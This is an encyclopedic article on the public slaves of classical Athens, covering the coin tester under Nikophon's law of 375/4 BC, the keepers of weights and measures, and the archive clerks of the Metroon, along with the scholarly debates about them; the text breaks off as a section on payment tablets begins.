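# Public slaves in the government of classical Athens

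## The Athenian democracy and the slaves it owned

Public slaves belonged to the city of Athens rather than to a private owner, and in the fifth and fourth centuries BC they did much of the permanent work of its government. Athens was a direct democracy. Adult male citizens voted on its decrees in person, and ordinary men chosen by lot held most offices for a single year. But somebody had to find last year's decrees, tell good silver from bad, list the temple treasures and guard the prison, and a farmer chosen by lot had no reason to know how to do these jobs. To get skilled and continuous administration, the city relied largely on buying slaves who could provide it.

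Athens at its most democratic used slaves to keep order among its citizens and test their coins. The survey chapter *V. Slaves in Public Service* (1997) calls this practice "at first sight a puzzle". The kings of Persia officially called their ministers slaves, and Greeks thought it a disgrace and a mark of despotism that ordinary Persians had to obey such men.

### Office by lot, for a year

The fullest ancient account of the system is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise of the later fourth century attributed to Aristotle, though a pupil may have written it. Citizens were men of eighteen or over whose parents both came from citizen families. They could attend the Assembly, which voted on decrees and met four times in each tenth of the year. By the time of the treatise, the city paid them a drachma to attend an ordinary meeting and a drachma and a half (nine obols) to attend the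 principal one. There they voted on whether the magistrates, the current officeholders, were doing their work properly.

The Council of five hundred prepared the Assembly's agenda, and the Assembly could vote only on what was on it. The Athenians chose fifty councillors by lot from each of the ten tribes into which citizens were divided. The councillors met every day except holidays and took part in the work of most other magistrates. Their president, also chosen by lot, served for one night and one day and could never serve again. During that time he held the city's seal and the keys to the sanctuaries where the treasures and public records were kept. Jurors were also chosen by lot, from among citizens over thirty, and sat in panels of 201 or 401 for private suits, depending on the sum at stake.

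Magistrates usually worked in boards, often of ten men, one from each tribe. The citizens elected their generals and other military officers, along with a few civilian officials such as the superintendent of springs, but filled the routine posts by lot. A general could serve any number of times. According to Aristotle, a man could hold any other office only once, except that he could serve on the Council twice. Ismard (2014), in *The Single Body of the City*, an article on public slavery in Greek cities, gives a looser rule that banned holding a magistracy in two consecutive years. Under either rule, hardly anyone stayed in a post long enough to become good at it.

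The city also did not test officials for skill before they took office. The nine archons, who held some of its oldest offices, answered questions about their parents, their family tombs and household cults, their taxes and their military service. An old law reserved the treasurership of Athena for the richest class, but in practice the man chosen by lot took the post even if he was poor. One small job in the courts shows part of the reasoning, which treated long experience as a danger. A citizen hung up the jurors' tickets during the draw that assigned them to cases, and Aristotle explains that he too was chosen by lot because a man who always did the job might tamper with the result.

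The city's other safeguard was the audit (*euthynai*). Ten councillors checked the magistrates' accounts in each tenth of the year. At the end of his term, every official gave his accounts to a board of auditors, who brought them before a court. If the jury found embezzlement or bribery, he had to repay ten times the sum. For three days afterwards, anyone could still lodge a written complaint with an examiner, who sat opposite the statue of his tribe's hero during market hours. An Athenian magistrate therefore began his job knowing little about it, left within the year and was liable with his property for how he had done it. Both he and the city needed good records, but he was not in office long enough to maintain them.

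### The public slave and his work

Two modern books study public slaves as a group. Oscar Jacob, in *Les esclaves publics à Athènes* (1928), collected the evidence for classical Athens and sorted the slaves into workers, police and employees. Paulin Ismard, in *La démocratie contre les experts* (2015; in English *Democracy's Slaves*, 2017), also covered the rest of the Greek world and asked why a democracy would want its experts to be slaves.

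The Greek term *dēmosios* (plural *dēmosioi*) means "public". In his article, Ismard explains that it covered both a function, working for the city, and a condition, slavery. A *dēmosios* received pay on a scale close to that of the magistrates, but he was not one of them. He could stay in the same job for years, and nothing suggests that he went through the magistrates' audit.

The word *dēmosios* alone may not prove that a man was a slave. Demont, in *L'esclave-expert et le citoyen* (2015), a review of Ismard's book, cites two texts that the epigrapher Louis Robert had noticed. One is an edict containing a complaint that free men were doing the work of public slaves. The other is an epitaph from the island of Imbros for a citizen of Tenedos and his son, a *dēmosios*. Robert concluded that a *dēmosios* whose name appears with his father's must have been a free man in public employment. Ismard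 replies that ancient literature always ties the word to slavery. The dispute matters most for late lists, such as those from Delos under Athenian rule in the second century BC, where a second name follows the slave's own. Hunt (2016), in *Paulin Ismard*, another review of the book, calls Ismard's reading of those second names as fathers' names controversial. There is less room for argument about the fourth century, since an Athenian law of that time provides for the purchase of a *dēmosios*.

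The known jobs ranged from expert work to sweeping up. The list below combines evidence from the treatise with the testimony Ismard collects.

| Work | Date of the evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping order at the Assembly, the Council, festivals and markets (the Scythian archers) | Fifth century BC; little after about 380 | Comedy, speeches, late dictionaries |
| Testing silver coins | 375/4 BC, probably already 398/7; still in 305/4 | Inscriptions |
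| Keeping and copying documents in the Metroon, the shrine that housed the archive | Fourth century BC | The treatise, speeches, inscriptions |
| Inventories and accounts for temples, dockyards and military campaigns | Fourth century BC and later | Inscriptions, speeches |
| Running the draw for jurors and counting their votes | Fourth century BC | The treatise |
| Guarding prisoners and carrying out executions | Fourth-century texts, some about 399 BC | Plato, speeches |
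| Mending roads and removing corpses from the streets | Later fourth century BC | The treatise |
| Carrying stone, weighing tools and keeping accounts at the sanctuary of Eleusis | 330s and 320s BC | Building accounts |
| Keeping the standard weights and measures | End of the second century BC | A decree |

The men in this list had little in common beyond their owner. Some were well known. The Assembly or the Council chose certain slaves for particular tasks by a show of hands, so many citizens must have had an opinion of these slaves' abilities. Eukles and Telophilos, who kept accounts in the fourth century, were chosen this way. But the stone carriers and street cleaners, as Ismard observes, were anonymous.

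### Forerunners

The origin of the institution is much less clear. Ismard dates it to the first decades of the fifth century, not long after the reforms of Cleisthenes in 508 BC began to move Athens toward democracy, and he thinks the two developments are connected. When a few families pass office among themselves, they also pass on the knowledge of how to do the work, but a city that draws new magistrates from the whole citizen body every year needs permanent staff to keep that knowledge.

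Ismard looks for precursors of the public slave in the archaic period, before about 500 BC. The *dēmiourgos* or "public worker" of the Homeric poems was a seer, doctor, carpenter or singer, usually an outsider, who served the community with a special skill and depended on a king's good will. Archaic cities also hired specialists on written terms. The historian Peter Green, reviewing the English edition (*Democracy's Slaves*, 2017) in the London Review of Books, describes a Cretan inscription of the late sixth century under which a town hired a man named Spensithios as its scribe and archivist for life, with a salary, exclusive rights and special guarantees of protection. Ismard argues that the holder of such a post was probably a slave. Some tyrants also ran their affairs through slave administrators, who could become powerful. Hunt notes, as Ismard himself acknowledges, that these men served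 in a ruler's household, while public slaves answered to a city.

Demont doubts that the public slave developed from the free craftsman of archaic times, and notes that Ismard himself calls the link tenuous and his conclusion hypothetical. If free craftsmen had gradually become public slaves, there should have been fewer of them afterwards, but classical Athens had many, including many citizens, and still called them *dēmiourgoi*. Demont also doubts that Daedalus, the mythical inventor whom kings held captive for his skill, can symbolize what democracy does to people with expert knowledge, as Ismard proposes.

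The terms Spensithios obtained are a further difficulty for Ismard's explanation, because a town would hardly need to promise exclusive rights and protection to a man it owned. Hunt describes the specialists in these inscriptions only as skilled non-citizens. Ismard has shown that they and the public slaves held similar positions, as capable outsiders who worked for a community and had no share in its politics. The older explanation of how public slavery began, which Demont sets beside Ismard's, needs fewer assumptions. It holds that the complicated institutions of the democracy created a demand for slaves, which a growing slave trade met.

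### Purchase and numbers

Athens got most of its public slaves by buying them. The clearest example is a law of 375/4 BC (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer), translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC*. The law required the Council to provide a coin tester for Piraeus, the harbour town, by appointing an existing public slave, if one was available, or buying one. The receivers, the board that collected and distributed public revenue, had to allocate the purchase price.

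Ismard finds the same expectation in other authors. The politician Aeschines recalled that the city had bought its Scythian archers early in the fifth century. Xenophon, who wanted Athens to build up a public slave workforce in the mid-fourth century, could think of no way to acquire the slaves except to buy them. Buying slaves took money, and Aristotle remarks in his *Politics* that cities that are well off appoint slaves to subordinate services. Ismard therefore connects the growth of public slavery in the fifth century with the wealth Athens drew from its empire.

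Historians can only guess how Athens acquired slaves who could read accounts or judge silver. Ismard imagines fairly specialised slave markets. Green, in the London Review of Books, thinks the slave market "not the most obvious source for literate experts" and supposes that the first generation learned on the job and then trained apprentices. Nikophon, who proposed the law of 375/4, evidently expected the Council to find a suitable man among the city's slaves or buy one, and he included no provision for training. By then, however, a tester already working in the city could have taught a newcomer.

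Athens made little use of other ways of acquiring slaves. Some children of public slaves probably followed their parents into service. The city also seized slaves from citizens who owed it money, but it usually sold them. Ismard, following Jacob, thinks this policy was deliberate, because a slave with a former master in Athens had connections there and might not serve the city alone. No ancient source gives this reason. But Athens also sold other people it could have kept as slaves. Aristotle reports that when a court ruled that a young man claiming citizenship was not entitled to it, the city sold him into slavery. Gifts of slaves from kings appear only later and elsewhere, for example at Delphi in the second century BC.

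The usual estimate of the number of public slaves is Ismard's, which Hunt reports as perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 beside 30,000 to 40,000 male citizens, or one public slave for every fifteen to forty citizens. The range is wide because there is little evidence. Jones (2018), in *Paulin Ismard. Democracy's Slaves*, points out that only one ancient figure survives for all the slaves of Athens, 400,000, which is close to twenty times the number of adult male citizens at the time. Modern estimates of the total differ by a factor of four, from about 50,000 to 200,000, so any count of the public slaves, who were a small part of that total, is very uncertain.

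The archers make the total harder to estimate. They numbered three hundred at first and may have reached a thousand by the late fifth century, which would equal Ismard's lower figure for all public slaves and half his higher one. A few decades later they almost disappear from the evidence, so an estimate for the 420s may be badly wrong for the 330s. The safest conclusion is that there were enough public slaves to staff every major institution, but few compared with the citizens they served.

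### The evidence and its dates

Public slaves appear only in ancient texts about other subjects, and each kind of text distorts the picture of them in a different way.

Inscriptions are the most direct evidence of the work public slaves did. Athens carved laws, inventories and building accounts on stone, often with the name of the slave who had done the counting. The laws show what the Assembly or the lawmakers wanted, but seldom whether anyone obeyed. Many stones are also broken. Ismard relies heavily on a phrase in the decree about weights and measures that he takes to mean "public service". Editors restored the phrase by comparing two damaged copies, and Demont objects that it is late, occurs only once, and should read slightly differently.

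Speakers in court and in the Assembly mentioned public slaves in passing, to audiences who saw them every week, and had little reason to lie about such details. Their claims about opponents are less reliable. Calling a man the son of a public slave was a useful insult, so a speech that does this is poor evidence of his parentage. Comic poets wanted laughs, and Aristophanes used the archers to get them. The *Constitution of the Athenians* is sober and systematic, but its subject is the magistrates, and it treats slaves as equipment, such as the body of men whom the city assigns to the road commissioners. The standard English translation calls the *dēmosios* who kept the tablets of rents and taxes "the public clerk", so its readers cannot tell that he was a slave.

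Dictionaries and marginal notes from the Roman and Byzantine periods fill some of the gaps. Their compilers worked from books now lost, between five hundred and fourteen hundred years after the events, and historians can rarely tell whether a statement comes from a good source or is a guess about a line of Aristophanes.

This evidence is spread unevenly over time. For the fifth century we have a good deal about the archers, much of it from comedy or later writers, but very little about clerks, although one inscription records that the Council's attendants had reserved seats in the theatre. The fourth century is the best documented, with laws, accounts, speeches and the treatise all covering the same institutions within a few decades. In the Hellenistic period, which began with the death of Alexander the Great in 323 BC, inscriptions continue and record more names and honours, but Macedonian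 kings often controlled Athens, and its democracy was repeatedly interrupted.

Ismard criticizes Jacob for stopping at the classical period and ignoring even Delos. Hunt criticizes Ismard for nearly the opposite, combining evidence from different centuries and systems of government, sometimes without enough justification. Hunt's caution is more useful for understanding how a democracy used its slaves. A decree from the end of the second century BC shows how Athens looked after its weights and measures then, but it is at most weak evidence for the time of Pericles, three hundred years earlier.

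## The coin tester and the keepers of weights and measures

The fullest surviving account of a public slave's job is Nikophon's law of 375/4 BC on silver coinage. Nearly the whole text survives on a marble slab that excavators removed in August 1970 from the wall of a drain in the Agora, the main square and market of Athens. Stroud (1974) published the text with a long commentary in *An Athenian Law on Silver Coinage*, and most of what historians now say about the coin tester (*dokimastēs*) is based on this inscription.

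The job of coin tester existed before Nikophon's law. Nikophon gave the city's tester detailed instructions but assumed that the post already existed, and he set a second tester's pay by reference to the first tester's without stating the amount.

### The law clause by clause

The law opens by requiring people to accept Attic silver coin if it is really silver and bears the public stamp. Athenian silver coins, which historians call owls, had the head of Athena on the front and an owl with the first letters of the city's name on the back. A coin had to meet both conditions because neither guaranteed the other. As Stroud points out, someone with access to the mint could strike bad metal with the official dies, and a foreign king could put an owl on good silver.

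Stroud infers that Athens had to order its own people to accept its coins because sellers were refusing owls for fear of fakes. This was awkward for Athens, which had begun leading a new league of allies two years earlier and could hardly expect them to accept coins that its own shopkeepers refused. Nikophon's proposal went through the lawmakers (*nomothetai*), a special body that passed laws, as distinct from the Assembly's decrees. Its last clause required the Council's secretary to demolish any inscribed decree that contradicted the law.

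The tester had to sit every day "among the tables" of the bankers and money-changers, which were probably in the north-west corner of the Agora, near where the slab was found. On days when payments to the city were due, he joined the receivers in the Council chamber instead. Many of these payments came in the ninth of the ten parts of the Council's year, so he may often have been away from the market then, and the law provided no substitute.

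If a coin was good Attic silver, the tester approved it. If it was a sound foreign coin of the same type as the Attic, he gave it back to the person who had brought it. If it had a bronze or lead core, or was debased in some other way, he cut it through and deposited it with the Council. It then belonged to the Mother of the Gods, whose shrine was the Metroon.

A seller who refused a coin that the tester had approved lost the goods he had for sale that day. Enforcement depended on denunciations, and the place of the offence decided who received them. Denunciations from the grain market went to the grain guardians, and those from elsewhere in the city went to the conveners of the People, a board of thirty who also helped control attendance and pay at the Assembly. In Piraeus the managers of the import market dealt with everything except grain. These officials could settle cases of up to ten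 drachmas themselves but had to take larger ones to a jury court. A successful denouncer received half the proceeds, which gave a customer with a rejected coin a reason to complain.

The law also provided for another tester in Piraeus, to serve shipowners and merchants. Stroud suggests that if the Council had to buy one, it might have found him in the household of a banker or silversmith. The tester was to sit beside a stele (an upright stone) of Poseidon, with a second copy of the law in front of the stele. Its location is now unknown.

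His pay was to start on the day the Council appointed him, at the same rate as his colleague's. The receivers had to find the money for the rest of that year, and after that it would come from the fund that paid the mint workers. Stroud suggests that the funding was split this way because the mint's allocation for the year covered only its existing staff. The lawmakers evidently did not want to wait for the next allocation.

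### Three coins at the tester's table

Suppose an Athenian trader wants to buy twelve drachmas' worth of wine from a stall in the Agora and offers three tetradrachms (four-drachma coins), each with an owl on the back. The seller has heard about fakes and refuses the coins, so the trader takes them to the tester.

The first coin is good silver from the Athenian mint. The tester approves it, and the seller must accept it. If he still refuses, the trader can denounce him to the conveners. There is sixty drachmas' worth of wine on the stall, so the case would presumably exceed the ten-drachma limit and go to a jury court. If the trader won, he could expect to receive thirty drachmas.

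The second coin is also good silver, but an Egyptian ruler struck it to pay Greek mercenaries. The tester hands it back. Historians disagree about whether the seller must then take it.

The third coin is bronze with a thin coating of silver. The tester cuts it through and keeps it, so the trader loses four drachmas. The law provides no compensation, even if he took the coin in good faith, and doesn't specify what happens to him next. Stroud thinks some inquiry into the origin of such coins must have followed, probably through the Council, since a separate law punished counterfeiting with death. The trader leaves the table with either four or eight drachmas that the seller must accept, depending on the status of the Egyptian owl.

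### The dispute over foreign owls

Imitations of Athenian coins were common in the early fourth century. Egypt had no active silver coinage but employed many Greek mercenaries, who wanted money they recognised. At Tel el-Athrib in Egypt, archaeologists have found a die for striking Athenian owls. Other imitations probably came from Syria and elsewhere in the Near East. Most were made of good silver.

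Stroud thought that the law forced sellers to accept these coins once the tester had found them sound. On his reading, the tester approved a coin by recognising it as good and handing it back, and the penalty for refusal applied to all approved silver. He suggested that Athens wanted to encourage foreign rulers to strike good owls. He also argued that imports could not have caused the loss of confidence, because the lawmakers would not have treated them so favourably if they had. But this second argument assumes that his reading of the law is correct.

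Giovannini (1975), in *Athenian Currency in the Late Fifth and Early Fourth Century B.C*, replied that the tester returned a sound foreign coin because he had no reason to confiscate it, and that the law neither required the seller to accept it nor forbade him to. His main evidence is the law's wording. The opening sentence sets two conditions, silver and the public stamp, and the next requires the tester to approve coins on these terms. An Egyptian owl of good silver meets only the first condition.

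Stroud objected in a letter that an approved coin could be any coin found to be good. Giovannini answered in an addendum that the verb *dokimazein*, "test" or "approve", already refers specifically to those two conditions near the start of the law. It is unlikely to mean something broader ten lines later, in the clause that punishes refusal. Christophe Feyel published an article on this verb and related words in 2003.

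A practical argument supports the same view. If sellers had to accept every sound imitation, they would have needed an expert to examine each one, since imitations differed in weight and purity as well as origin. Foreign mints would also have had a reason to make more of them. The numismatist T. V. Buttrey, who agreed with Giovannini, thought Athens could protect its currency only by refusing to make any foreign imitation legal tender.

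The stone is damaged at a crucial point. The word "foreign" rests on traces of a single letter, which Stroud read as xi, the first letter of the Greek *xenikon*. The general sense is fairly secure, because the surviving words describe something with the same stamp as the Attic, and nobody would describe an Attic coin that way. The words just before "return it" are less certain. Stroud tentatively supplied "if it is good", which fits the space and contrasts with the bad coins in the next clause. Thomas Martin examined the stone and concluded that this restoration was unsound, because a surviving stroke looks like part of a different letter.

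The Attic Inscriptions Online translation has "test cut it (?)" here, which would mean that the tester cut the foreign coin before returning it. The reading is uncertain, but it would solve a problem that both older readings leave open. Once a sound imitation had been returned, neither its owner nor the next seller could easily have told it from an approved coin unless it had a visible cut.

Giovannini has the better case about the law because his argument depends on the well-preserved opening rather than the gap. His account of the background is weaker. He thought that the Athenian mint produced too few coins after Sparta defeated the city in 404 BC, that imitations filled the shortage, and that forgers took advantage of the confusion. In 2011, John Kroll argued that the city's coinage in the first half of the fourth century was very large. The fakes may have multiplied for some other reason,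 and no ancient writer explains why confidence in the coinage failed in 375.

### How to test silver

Nikophon's law gave no instructions for testing coins, presumably because a competent tester already knew how. Stroud thinks the tester probably used a touchstone, a dark, fine-grained stone on which metal leaves a streak when rubbed. He would have compared the coin's streak with one from silver of known quality. This would have worked well for debased silver, where the bad metal ran all the way through, but a light rub on a plated coin would have sampled only the plating.

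To detect plated coins, he needed his other senses. The philosopher Epictetus, in lectures that his pupil Arrian wrote down in the early second century AD, describes a coin tester who uses sight, touch and smell, and throws the coin down to hear it ring. This evidence comes from the Roman Empire, centuries later, but an Athenian could have done the same. He could also weigh the coin. A full Athenian tetradrachm weighed about 17 grams, and two plated examples from the Agora now weigh 12.55 and 13.56 grams, although corrosion may account for some of the difference. A third plated tetradrachm, in the national collection in Athens, weighs 16.79 grams, so a tester who relied on weight alone might have accepted it.

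A coin's appearance could also mislead, because genuine coins often had small faults from worn dies or careless striking, and some fakes were probably struck from the official dies. The tester therefore needed to have handled a great many coins, and a citizen chosen by lot for a one-year term would only have begun to learn the job.

The surest test was to cut into the metal, as people often did in the Near East. Stroud argues that under Nikophon's law the tester made the cut after he had detected a fake, to stop anyone from using it again. Test cuts on coins from Greek hoards tend to be small and near the edge, but some plated owls have a broad gash right across the face, which exposes the core.

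Such coins are the best evidence that someone carried out the law. By 1974 excavators in the Agora had recovered twenty-two plated owls. Only three had the deep gash, but two of these came from the immediate area of the Council chamber and the Metroon, where the law sent condemned coins. Stroud concluded that a tester had cut them and the Council had placed them in the shrine. This fits the law well, though two coins are a small sample. Nobody had defaced the other nineteen, so they had either never reached a tester or got past him.

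The practice was already old, and it existed outside Athens too. At the sanctuary of Poseidon at Isthmia, near Corinth, archaeologists found three counterfeit coins of sixth-century types with the same kind of gash. Officials had evidently been detecting forgeries since the early days of Greek coinage.

### What the tester decided and who could correct him

Ismard rightly describes the two testers as the only judges of whether a disputed coin was valid. The law gave neither buyer nor seller an appeal against the tester's finding. When officials or jurors heard a denunciation, they had to decide whether the seller had refused an approved coin, but the law did not require them to test the coin again.

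The tester had no power over people and could not fine a seller, seize his goods or question the owner of a fake coin. Citizen officials dealt with everything that followed from his finding, and they could also punish him. The conveners supervised the tester in the city, and the managers of the import market supervised his colleague in Piraeus. A copy of the law stood at each post, so any customer who could read could check whether the tester was following his instructions.

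The law punished everyone in the process who failed to play his part.

| Person | Offence | Penalty | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, a public slave | Absent from his post, or not testing as the law required | Fifty lashes | The conveners in the city; presumably the market managers in Piraeus |
| Free seller | Refusing approved coin | Loss of the goods on sale that day | The responsible officials, or a jury court above ten drachmas |
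| Slave seller, male or female | Refusing approved coin | Fifty lashes, probably as well as loss of the goods | The responsible officials |
| Responsible official | Not acting as the law required | Removal from office and up to 500 drachmas | The Council, after a report by an Athenian |
| Court presidents | Not providing a court on request | A fine, perhaps of 1,000 drachmas (the figure is missing) | Not stated |

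The fine of five hundred drachmas was the largest the Council could impose on its own authority. A citizen later in the century would have had to attend five hundred ordinary Assembly meetings to earn that much. But the magistrate paid only after someone had reported him and the Council had convicted him. The law prescribes a whipping for the tester without mentioning an accuser or a hearing. Fifty lashes seems to have been the usual number in Athens and perhaps the legal maximum, and liability to flogging was itself a mark of slave status.

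The flogging clause may have covered bad findings as well as absence, since a tester who passed fakes for a bribe was not testing according to the law. His supervisors would have found it much easier to prove that he had wrongly condemned a coin than that he had wrongly approved one. A condemned coin went to the Council with its core exposed, so the councillors could see whether it was bronze. A bad coin that he approved went back into circulation, and nothing connected it with him unless another seller challenged it. The procedure therefore gave coin owners better protection against a tester who was too strict than it gave sellers against one who was too lenient.

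### Lakon and the box of false staters

One earlier tester may have been called Lakon. The treasurers who looked after the goddess Athena's property on the Acropolis listed it every year, and their inventory for 398/7 BC includes counterfeit staters (a general Greek word for a standard large coin) in a sealed box, "from Lakon". The same entry appears in the lists of at least seven later years.

Stroud suggested that Lakon was a public slave who did the same work as the tester in Nikophon's law. The inventory omits his father's name and local district, which it might have given for a citizen, and another Athenian inscription of the period records a slave called Lakon. The treatment of the coins also fits, since the law of 375/4 sent fakes to a god's property for safekeeping and these fakes were in Athena's keeping. If Stroud is right, Nikophon changed where the city stored fakes but not the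 basic procedure.

"From Lakon" could also mean that the city had confiscated the coins from a man named Lakon, perhaps a foreigner living in Athens. Dina Peppas-Delmousou, who studied the entry before the law was discovered, thought that Lakon was the citizen presiding over the Council's standing committee and that he had stamped the false coins with the public seal. But a public seal might have made a fake look more trustworthy, and no false coin with such a stamp seems to have survived. Stroud's view that the seal was on the box is more plausible.

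Ismard accepts Lakon as the probable tester. He translates the entry as saying that Lakon marked the staters with the public seal, and he concludes that the city entrusted its seal to the slave. But the Greek preposition (*para*) ordinarily means that the coins came from Lakon, and it need not identify who sealed them. By Aristotle's time, at least, the Council's president held the seal. Lakon may well have been a tester, but the entry is poor evidence that a slave held the city's seal.

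### The keepers of weights and measures

About 250 years after Nikophon's law, public slaves looked after Athens' standard weights and measures. The evidence is a decree of about 120 BC (IG II² 1013), which Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about weights and measures* translates in full. Like the coin tester, these slaves helped strangers trust a transaction, but they had less to judge because they kept standards against which other people could check their own weights and measures.

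The rules in the decree show why they needed one, since few shoppers could have worked them out at a stall. A commercial mina, a unit for weighing goods, was equal to the weight of 138 drachmas of silver coin. The seller also had to add a make-weight of 12 drachmas, so the buyer received 150 drachmas' weight. For five minas the make-weight was one more mina, and for a talent, or sixty minas, it was five. The extra came to about 9 per cent on one mina, 20 per cent on five and 8 per cent on a talent. Dried fruit and nuts had separate rules, with heaped measures of fixed depth and width.

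Public slaves kept the city's master measures in three places. One slave was stationed in the Agora, in the "Sunshade" (*Skias*), which Willocx, in *For good measure*, identifies with the Tholos, the round building where the Council's standing committee dined. Another was in Piraeus, and a third at Eleusis, the sanctuary town west of Athens. The slaves had to keep the measures safe and give copies to officials and anyone else who needed them. They could not alter the master measures or take them out of the buildings, with an exception for marked lead copies.

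Citizen officials had to make sellers use correct measures. An official who failed to do so, or who changed the size of a measure, owed 1,000 drachmas to the goddesses of Eleusis. If a seller used too small a vessel, the official auctioned the contents and destroyed the vessel. Willocx compares this destruction with the cutting of false coins, and some surviving Athenian weights show signs of shearing. It is unclear whether the authorities then melted down the sheared weights, dedicated them or did something else with them.

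The most unusual part of the decree deals with the handover from one keeper to the next. The outgoing slave had to give his successor all the master measures with a list of them, and replace any he had destroyed. Editors have supplied some of the words behind both duties, but the decree clearly required him to deposit in the Metroon a handwritten account of what he had received and passed on. Anyone could then compare successive accounts to find out who had lost a weight.

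Citizens had used a similar procedure earlier. An inscription of 222/1 BC, which Willocx discusses, lists the standards that one board of measure inspectors passed to its successors. By about 120 BC the slaves who held the standards were producing such records themselves. Their records served part of the purpose of the magistrates' audit but covered only the objects in their care, and the decree does not mention a jury.

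The penalties also differed from those in Nikophon's law. The keepers could be whipped, apparently for charging people money, although the text is broken here. The decree does not fix the number of lashes, and the supervisors were to punish according to the seriousness of the offence. At the "Sunshade" the supervisors were the Council's standing committee and the general in charge of the heavy infantry. In Piraeus the supervisor was the manager of the harbour, and at Eleusis the supervisors were the chief priest and the men who supervised the festival. For offences involving the standards, the decree applied the existing law to officials, private individuals and public slaves alike, and put the Areopagos, an old council of former archons, in charge of enforcing it.

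### "Free service" or "another public service"

A keeper who did not deposit his handwritten account faced a different penalty. In the version that Attic Inscriptions Online translates, he could not hold "another public service". A different restoration, on which Ismard relies, makes the phrase *eleuthera leitourgia*, literally "free service". If he is right about its meaning, Athenians had a special expression for the work of public slaves that connected it with the freedom of the community they served. The phrase could also more literally mean the kind of service that free men performed, but it would be strange to threaten a slave with the loss of that.

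The text of the decree is not reliable enough to support strong conclusions. The main copy stood on the Acropolis and is now lost. Editors know it only from a transcript that Michel Fourmont, a French priest, made in Athens in 1729. A small fragment of another copy was found in the Agora in 1934. Doyen (2016), in *Ex schedis Fourmonti*, showed that earlier editors had relied on a neat version that Fourmont's nephew made at least ten years after the visit, introducing many mistakes. In one line, the nephew omitted a gap of about ten letters that his uncle had marked.

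Fourmont's own draft survives and improves the text in several places, including the words about the handwritten account. But Doyen lists the main differences between the two manuscripts, and none is in the disputed phrase, so the draft does not settle the question. Demont's objections to the phrase still apply. "Another public service" is the safer choice because it gives an ordinary meaning without requiring a unique idiom.

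In classical Athens a *leitourgia* was usually an expensive service that a rich citizen performed for the city, such as maintaining a warship for a year. By the late second century the word could cover service more generally, and here it refers to the work of slaves. Whether or not the text included "free", a keeper with no account in the archive could not move on to another post. This penalty would have worried him only if such posts were worth having, presumably for the pay.

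## Clerks of the archive and the public accounts

The keepers of weights and measures had to deposit their handwritten accounts in the Metroon, where other public slaves looked after the city's documents. These slaves, and those who kept accounts elsewhere, had less formal power than the coin tester. The tester settled disputes on the spot, while a clerk mostly recorded, stored or copied what others had decided. But the clerk often knew where the record was, while the citizen he worked for might have taken office only that month.

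### What the archive held

The Athenians wrote their official documents on papyrus and wooden tablets, almost none of which survive. Because hundreds of inscriptions survive, some historians have concluded that the text on stone was usually the only official copy of a law or decree in the fifth century BC. Sickinger (1999), in *Literacy, Documents, and Archives in the Ancient Athenian Democracy*, argues that the inscriptions were a small selection from a much larger body of records. He counted 240 inscribed laws and decrees from before 403/2 BC. About half honour individuals or deal with foreign states, and only nine are mainly about domestic matters other than religion. Yet Aristotle knew of several domestic laws from the 450s, including the one that restricted citizenship to people with two citizen parents. The simplest explanation is that the Athenians kept such laws on wood or papyrus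 and never carved them.

Some of these records lasted a long time. In 423/2 the Athenians inscribed four decrees about Methone, a small city in Macedonia, on one stone, although they had passed three of them earlier in the decade. Faraguna, in *Documents, Public Information and the Historian*, adds a decree of 422/1 for Polypeithes of Siphnos, which a mason carved about twenty years after the vote. The decree gives the exact day of the meeting, which inscriptions of the time usually leave out and which probably came from the copy on file. Krateros, who collected Athenian decrees, could still find the documents from a treason trial of 411/10 more than a century later.

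In the fifth century these records were probably kept in the Council's chamber. The Metroon, next door, became the archive around the end of the century, perhaps in connection with the revision of the city's laws on which the citizen Nikomachos worked. Sickinger's *Public Records and Archives in Classical Athens* (1999) discusses the Metroon's contents, including laws, decrees and other records of the Council and Assembly, financial accounts, and documents from the sellers (*pōlētai*), the board that leased out public property and tax contracts. Other records were kept elsewhere. Magistrates who prepared court cases usually filed the indictments themselves, and each of the roughly 140 villages of Attica had its own register of citizens.

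### Finding a decree

The prytany secretary was the citizen responsible for the archive. A prytany was the tenth of the year during which one tribe's councillors acted as the Council's standing committee. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the secretary was chosen by lot, had charge of the documents, kept the decrees, checked all the other records and attended the Council.

The secretary had little time to learn the job. Henry's study of the Athenian secretaries shows that the city still appointed ten a year in 366/5, one for each prytany, so the post changed hands about every five weeks. By 363/2 one man held it for the whole year. Even then, a slave who stayed in the archive for ten years would have worked under ten secretaries.

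The best evidence for the slave's part comes from Demosthenes' prosecution of his rival Aeschines in 343 BC. Three years earlier, Aeschines had declined to serve on an embassy, swearing that he was unable to go. Demosthenes told the jury that this sworn statement was in the Metroon, among the records of which "the public caretaker is in charge", in the translation that Ismard quotes. The "caretaker" is a *dēmosios*. Demosthenes mentioned him only to tell the jurors where the statement was, and had no reason to invent him.

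Inscriptions from the end of the century show similar slaves at work. Ismard cites a decree of 307/6 about repairing the city walls as evidence that magistrates consulted the archive slaves when they needed a document. In an account from about the same time, a slave called Skylax fetches financial records for a magistrate. Another decree (IG II² 583) required a public slave to copy out an earlier grant of *isoteleia*, a privileged tax status, to a foreign resident. A mason was to inscribe the grant from this copy, so the slave's copy determined what the public would read.

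How much skill this work took depends on how the archive was organised. Faraguna thinks the documents were probably filed by year and prytany. If so, a magistrate who knew when the Assembly had passed a decree could have sent almost any literate person to find it. The search was much harder if he remembered only the subject. The Assembly met forty times a year, so searching ten years of decrees meant going through the business of four hundred meetings, and no source mentions an index by subject. An experienced slave who remembered roughly when a decree was passed could save a magistrate days of reading.

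Historians disagree about whether the archive was orderly enough for this. Rosalind Thomas, who emphasised how much Athenians still relied on memory and the spoken word, thought that they produced documents without making much systematic use of old ones. Sickinger considers this too pessimistic, and the delayed inscriptions support him, because someone found those texts years later. This evidence comes from before the Metroon became the archive, and conditions there are unlikely to have been worse. But failed searches left no inscriptions, so we only know about the successful ones.

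Ismard, citing Sickinger's book, infers that the secretary had no authority over the classifying, storing and copying of documents, and that the slaves had some independence in these tasks. The first inference goes too far, since Aristotle puts the secretary in charge of the documents without any such limit. More likely, the secretary was responsible for the archive but let the slaves run it, because he would leave office before he could reorganise it.

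### The payment tablets

Aristotle gives the most detailed description of a clerk's routine in his account of how people paid the city what they owed.

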